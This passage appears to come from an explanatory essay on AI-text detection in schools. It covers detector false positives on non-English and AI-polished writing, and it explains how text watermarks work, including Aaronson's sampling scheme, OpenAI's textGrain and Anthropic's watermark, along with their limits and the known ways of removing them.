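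Ozaman did not test the big commercial detectors, which do not list Kazakh as a supported language. Turnitin's detector gives no AI report for unsupported languages, which is safer than giving a wrong one. The human-written texts were also imperfect. Ozaman judged only 33 of a fresh sample of 52 to be sound, and some of the rest were cut off or read like machine translation.

Part of the study supports defenders of detection. Ozaman built a detector for Kazakh that flagged 0.9% of human passages and caught 85.2% of AI text from the models in its training data, though Ozaman chose the final settings after seeing test results. The detector caught only 61.3% of text from two models built for Kazakh. A simpler version had an AUC of 0.998 but still flagged 7.6% of human passages at its default threshold, and 24.4% when Ozaman cut the passages to 50 words. So a detector with a near-perfect AUC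 can still wrongly flag students' work if the vendor set its threshold on other kinds of writing.

### Text that a person and an AI both wrote

The tests that favour detectors mostly compare texts written entirely by a person with texts written entirely by an AI. Many students do something in between, such as asking a chatbot to correct the grammar of an essay they wrote.

Saha and Feizi (2025), in *Almost AI, Almost Human*, tested detectors on AI-polished versions of 300 human texts from before chatbots were common. Five language models polished each text to various degrees, producing about 14,700 samples. When Llama 2, a small model from 2023, made edits that were meant to be "extremely minor", ZeroGPT flagged 32% of the results, Pangram 43% and GPTZero 65%.

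These three figures probably overstate the problem, because Llama 2 seems to have edited more heavily than it was told to. Saha and Feizi discarded polished texts that had drifted too far from the original meaning, and they kept only 744 of a possible 1,200 from Llama 2, compared with 1,152 from the newer GPT-4o. With GPT-4o, detection rates after minimal polishing still ranged from 10% to 75%, depending on the detector. Several detectors also flagged lightly polished texts about as often as heavily rewritten ones. One flagged 48% of texts with minor changes and 52% of those with major ones, so a teacher could not tell from a flag how heavily a text had been edited.

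The problem also appears in Arabic. *AI Text Detectors and the Misclassification of Slightly Polished Arabic Text* (2025) reports that Originality.ai was 96% accurate on ordinary articles but flagged 88% of human articles after either of two AI models had lightly polished them. *Style as a Confound* (2026) compared 135,389 academic documents before and after professional human editing and found that some detectors were more likely to flag the edited version.

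A February 2026 test is weaker evidence against commercial detectors than it looks. Hadra and colleagues (2026) ran 192 texts through Originality.ai and Turnitin, including essays by students learning English, professional writing, AI text and human-AI hybrids. Originality.ai classified 69% of the texts correctly and Turnitin 61%. The detectors had to label each text as human, hybrid or AI, so random guessing would score about 33%, rather than the 50% expected with two categories.

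Hybrids account for much of the poor result, since Originality.ai recognised 2% of them and Turnitin 31%. Hadra and colleagues' averages imply that Originality.ai was right about 89% of the time on texts written wholly by a person or wholly by an AI, if both kinds count equally. Turnitin was right only about 61% of the time on the same texts, so hybrids do not explain its score. Both tools did worse on longer texts. The theory that more text should help applies to the best possible detector, and a real one need not improve with length.

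Turnitin looked better in a test by Lucky Atamhenwan, described in *Study finds detectors struggle to accurately identify amount of AI content* (Luckhurst, 2026). Of the 81 sample essays, it flagged none of those written without AI, but it struggled with those written partly by AI.

Whether a detector is wrong to flag an essay polished with AI depends on the course's rules. The flag is correct if the course bans all AI, but if AI help with grammar is allowed, the detector has flagged a student who followed the rules. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) separates judging whether a text resembles AI writing from establishing how someone produced it, and even a detector that is excellent at judging resemblance may not establish how the text was produced.

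Jabarian and Imas suggest that schools set a strict limit on false positives, which they expect would leave light AI assistance mostly unflagged. They did not test this, and the evidence from research abstracts is against it. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* reports that Pangram flagged about 80% of human-written abstracts that an AI had refined, and that raising the threshold from 0.4 to 0.6 barely changed that share.

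## The case for marking AI text when it is generated

Instead of judging a text by its wording alone, the company running a language model can put a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern, into the text as the model generates it and look for that pattern later. OpenAI pointed toward this approach in its withdrawal note when it promised research on provenance techniques for text. It already had a working prototype of a text watermark by November 2022, before ChatGPT came out.

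Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, was on leave at OpenAI when he designed the method for marking AI text as it is generated, and he later co-wrote the classifier announcement. He told the podcast AXRP (2023) that detectors face an endless cat-and-mouse game. Developers build language models to predict what a person would write, so any given detector should become less accurate as the models improve. Detector companies have kept pace so far by retraining their products, as Aaronson expected they would have to.

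OpenAI could also have stored everything its models wrote and searched the records on request. Aaronson thought that the search would have to match short snippets, because people edit AI text, and that the results could reveal what other users had been asking. He also thought a match would prove little if the text was so predictable that anyone might produce it.

### How Aaronson's watermark works

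A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability, and the software uses those probabilities to draw one at random. Aaronson's scheme leaves the probabilities alone and changes only how the software draws the token.

The software has a secret key. For each candidate token i, it feeds the key, the last few tokens and the candidate into a pseudorandom function, a calculation whose results look random to anyone without the key but come out the same every time. The result is a number r_i between 0 and 1. In the 2023 version the function looked at five tokens, the candidate and the four before it. If p_i is the model's probability for the candidate, the software picks the token with the largest value of

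r_i^(1/p_i)

Suppose the model gives "grey" a probability of 0.7 and "wet" a probability of 0.3, and the function gives them 0.5 and 0.9. Then "grey" scores 0.5^(1/0.7) ≈ 0.37 and "wet" scores 0.9^(1/0.3) ≈ 0.70, so the software writes "wet".

Over many different contexts "wet" still wins only 30% of the time. To someone without the key, each r is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, so the chance that token i scores below some value x is x^(p_i). The other tokens' probabilities add up to 1 − p_i, so the chance that they all score below x is x^(1−p_i). The probability density of token i winning with a score of exactly x is therefore

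p_i · x^(p_i−1) · x^(1−p_i) = p_i

This is the same for every x from 0 to 1, so token i is chosen with probability p_i, just as in an ordinary draw. The main side effect is that the same prompt always gives the same text. Aaronson suggested mixing in some true randomness where that matters, though this weakens the watermark.

To check a text, the watermark detector needs the key but not the prompt or the model's probabilities. It recalculates r for each token in the text and adds up ln(1/(1 − r)). In the example, "wet" adds ln 10 ≈ 2.3, while "grey" would have added only ln 2 ≈ 0.7. If a person wrote the text, each token adds 1 on average. In watermarked text the average is higher, because tokens with a high r tended to win, but how much higher depends on how open the model's choice was:

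| Model's options for the next token | Average amount added |
| --- | --- |
| One certain token | 1.0 |
| Two equally likely tokens | 1.5 |
| Ten equally likely tokens | 2.9 |

A token that the model was certain to choose adds no more evidence of a watermark than a human-written token would. A list of primes can therefore hardly carry a watermark, and the word after "The ball rolls down the" is nearly useless for detecting one.

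Most prose is somewhere in between, so detection depends heavily on length. If one token in five were an even choice between two options and the rest were certain, the sum over 200 tokens would average 220 with the watermark and 200 without it, with random variation of about 14 either way. With the threshold set for a 1% false positive rate, the detector would catch about 16% of such watermarked texts at 200 tokens and about 78% at 1,000.

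Aaronson proved more generally that the number of tokens needed grows with (1/δ²) · log(1/α), where δ is the average entropy per token (a measure of how unpredictable the model's choices are) and α is the acceptable chance of error. Halving the entropy quadruples the text needed, while cutting the error rate from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000 only doubles it.

For students, the scheme's most attractive feature is that a plain style or a small vocabulary shouldn't make a false flag on honest writing more likely, as it can with detectors that judge wording. A person's word choices have no connection to the key.

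### Removing the pattern

In *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*, given in November 2022, Aaronson said that a few hundred tokens seemed to be enough for a reasonable signal. The signal would survive if someone added or deleted a few words or reordered sentences, because most of the short token sequences would remain intact.

Heavier editing can destroy most of the pattern. When the pattern uses five-token sequences, changing one token spoils up to five of them. If a student replaces a quarter of the tokens at random, only about 0.75^5, or 24%, of the sequences survive. Shorter sequences would survive better but make the pattern easier to notice.

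Aaronson had no defence against a student who asked for an essay in French and put it through Google Translate, or who had another model paraphrase it. Either method replaces nearly all the word sequences that carry the watermark.

If OpenAI published the key, anyone could check a text for the mark, but a cheat could also keep editing until the mark disappeared, and a rival could forge the mark on text that OpenAI's models never wrote. Even a public web page for checking would help the cheat, and Aaronson said in Axios' *AI expert Scott Aaronson on fighting plagiarism* (2025) that OpenAI was "leery" of offering one from the beginning for that reason. But if the key stays secret, everyone else has to trust the company's result.

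### Why OpenAI held it back

In 2022, Aaronson hoped that OpenAI would build the watermark into future GPT releases, but the company had still not done so by May 2026.

The Wall Street Journal, which had seen internal documents, reported much of the reason in August 2024. As Willison (2024) quotes the report, OpenAI commissioned a survey in April 2023 in which people worldwide supported an AI detection tool by four to one. OpenAI also surveyed ChatGPT users that month, and nearly 30% said they would use ChatGPT less if it had a watermark and a rival did not. When OpenAI withdrew the classifier that July, it already had a prototype of a better method and a commercial reason not to release it.

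OpenAI gave other reasons in an August 2024 update to *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024), saying it had put audio and images first because people widely considered them riskier. It said its text watermark held up against local changes but not against translation or rewriting by another model, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI has a "highly accurate" ChatGPT text detector, but won't release it* (2024). OpenAI called getting round the watermark "trivial". Another method was for a user to have the model insert a special character between words, then delete that character. This works against a scheme like Aaronson's because the software calculated each r with the extra character in place, so the numbers no longer match once it is deleted.

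OpenAI also worried that watermarking could be unfair to people who aren't native English speakers. A watermark would correctly flag someone who used ChatGPT to improve their English, and the harm would come from readers treating that as cheating. Biased detectors caused a different problem by flagging non-native speakers who had not used AI at all.

Despite similar limitations, Google had put its own text watermark, SynthID-Text, into the Gemini chatbot by October 2024. *Watermarking text in LLM outputs* quotes a passage describing this as, to Google's knowledge, the first such deployment at scale. Google had compared users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings for marked and unmarked answers and found no significant difference. InfoQ (2026) reports that Google also released SynthID-Text as open source.

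### Images and audio came first

Images are easier to mark than text, partly because an image file has room for a label. In 2024, OpenAI began attaching labels to DALL·E 3 images, using a standard from an industry group, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). A C2PA label is metadata with a cryptographic signature, so software can check who issued it. The label can also record how someone made or edited the file, which is much more information than a watermark can carry.

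The label is also easily lost through a screenshot or a change of file format, as OpenAI acknowledges in *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026). The company therefore added Google's SynthID watermark to its images as a second layer in May 2026, and to its audio in July. Anyone can upload a file to OpenAI's public verification tool, but the result is inconclusive if the tool finds no mark.

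Copying an essay out of a chat window leaves any file label behind. For text, the mark has to be in the words.

### The EU rule and textGrain

According to the Apache Software Foundation's *EU AI Act and copyright*, Article 50 of the Act requires providers of generative AI to put machine-readable marks on synthetic text, images, audio and video so that others can detect them as AI-generated. The requirement took effect on 2 August 2026, with a transition period for systems already on the market. It weakens the commercial argument against watermarks, since rivals serving the same users have to mark their text too.

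OpenAI announced its text watermark, textGrain, on 5 October 2026 in *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*. The company described text watermarking as an early technology with significant limitations and chose to introduce it in phases. Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* that eligible text from ChatGPT and from Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, would carry the mark for EU users on all plans "over the coming weeks". Businesses anywhere that build on OpenAI's models could turn it on for some of those models. ChatGPT's text would stay unmarked by default outside the EU, which OpenAI said would let it learn from real-world use.

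Like Aaronson's scheme, textGrain hides a statistical signal in the model's word choices. OpenAI said textGrain "matched or exceeded" the other approaches it had tested, including SynthID for text, but gave no figures for the comparison. It planned to release the technology as open source and to add details to its technical report in the following weeks.

OpenAI published detection rates for its watermark at a target false positive rate of 1%. The detector found the watermark in about 80% of psychology passages of 200 tokens (roughly 150 words) and about 95% of those of 400 tokens. Rates were "substantially lower" in subjects such as mathematics, where the wording is less flexible. Changing a quarter of the words reduced the rate to 17%, which is about what one would expect from a scheme that depends on short sequences of tokens.

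The school in the earlier example had 1,000 essays, 200 of them AI-written. If all 200 came from a marked version of ChatGPT, the school would catch 190 of them at the 400-token rates and wrongly flag 8 honest students. OpenAI's old classifier would have caught 52 and wrongly flagged 72. But if the cheats each changed a quarter of their words and the 17% rate applied, the school would catch only 34, and the 8 false flags would make up almost a fifth of all flags.

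On unedited text, these results are no better than Pangram's in Jabarian and Imas's test, though the two sets of passages aren't directly comparable. A 1% false positive rate is also too high for a university, as Vanderbilt's estimate showed. A full-length essay would allow a much stricter threshold, because the amount of text needed rises only slowly as the permitted false positive rate falls.

Schools can't run OpenAI's watermark detector in any case. OpenAI opened it only to researchers and expert organisations that apply and get approval, citing "the risk of missed watermarks and false positives". A month after the announcement, the Japanese company TIMEWELL (2026) could not confirm in a column that the mark had reached individual users.

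Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced a version of SynthID-Text in *How Claude's text watermark works*, published in August 2026, and traced the general approach to Aaronson's 2022 proposal. Anthropic applies the watermark worldwide because it has no durable way to limit it by region. By early December, its help page *How Claude marks AI-generated content* listed watermarks for 19 models, including several from before the August deadline. The watermark may be unreliable on six older models if a customer changes the settings that control word choice.

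Anthropic's watermark detector is in private preview. Eligible groups include educational organisations, regulators, journalists and researchers, but most people still can't test a text for the mark, as Stellman (2026) notes in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)*.

### Objections to watermarks

A watermark covers only the models that apply it, so a student can use an unmarked model or have one paraphrase a marked essay. Models with downloadable weights are the hardest case, because the person running the model controls the random draw and can leave the watermark out. Aaronson thought it an interesting open question whether a developer could build a watermark into the weights themselves. Brookings suggests the more modest goal of making evasion hard enough that most AI-generated content remains identifiable. That would probably catch students who paste in a popular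 chatbot's answer without much thought, but it would do little against a determined cheat. textGrain does little for American schools while ChatGPT's text is unmarked by default in the United States.

A missing watermark does not prove that a person wrote the text. The text may have come from another company's model, been too short to carry a detectable mark, or lost its mark in editing. Defenders of watermarks can accept this, since a positive result can still be useful. But teachers may read "no watermark found" as "human-written", which would reward students who removed the mark.

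A mark does not show how much a person contributed, which is a harder problem for schools. Anthropic says its watermark can't distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that Claude heavily edited. For example, if a student writes an essay in Spanish and has Claude translate it, Claude chooses every English word, so the mark is as strong as if the student had written nothing. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) raises the same concern about press releases that people draft and Claude only cleans up or translates.

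A watermark's signal grows with the number of words the AI chose. When Claude corrects only grammar and punctuation, the changes may be too few to register. That is an advantage over the detectors that flagged lightly polished essays about as often as heavily rewritten ones. But ArentFox Schiff's *AI Is Watermarking Its Own Words* warns that a watermark detector could still flag a mostly human passage because of AI-assisted editing. A school that allows some help from AI would therefore still have to ask the student how they used it.

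An accused student would again have just a number to dispute, and only the company with the key can produce it. The number has a clearer meaning than a detector's score, because the company can calculate how often unmarked writing would score as high by chance. An independent expert with access to the key could repeat the calculation for a hearing, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has announced a way for an accused student to request that.
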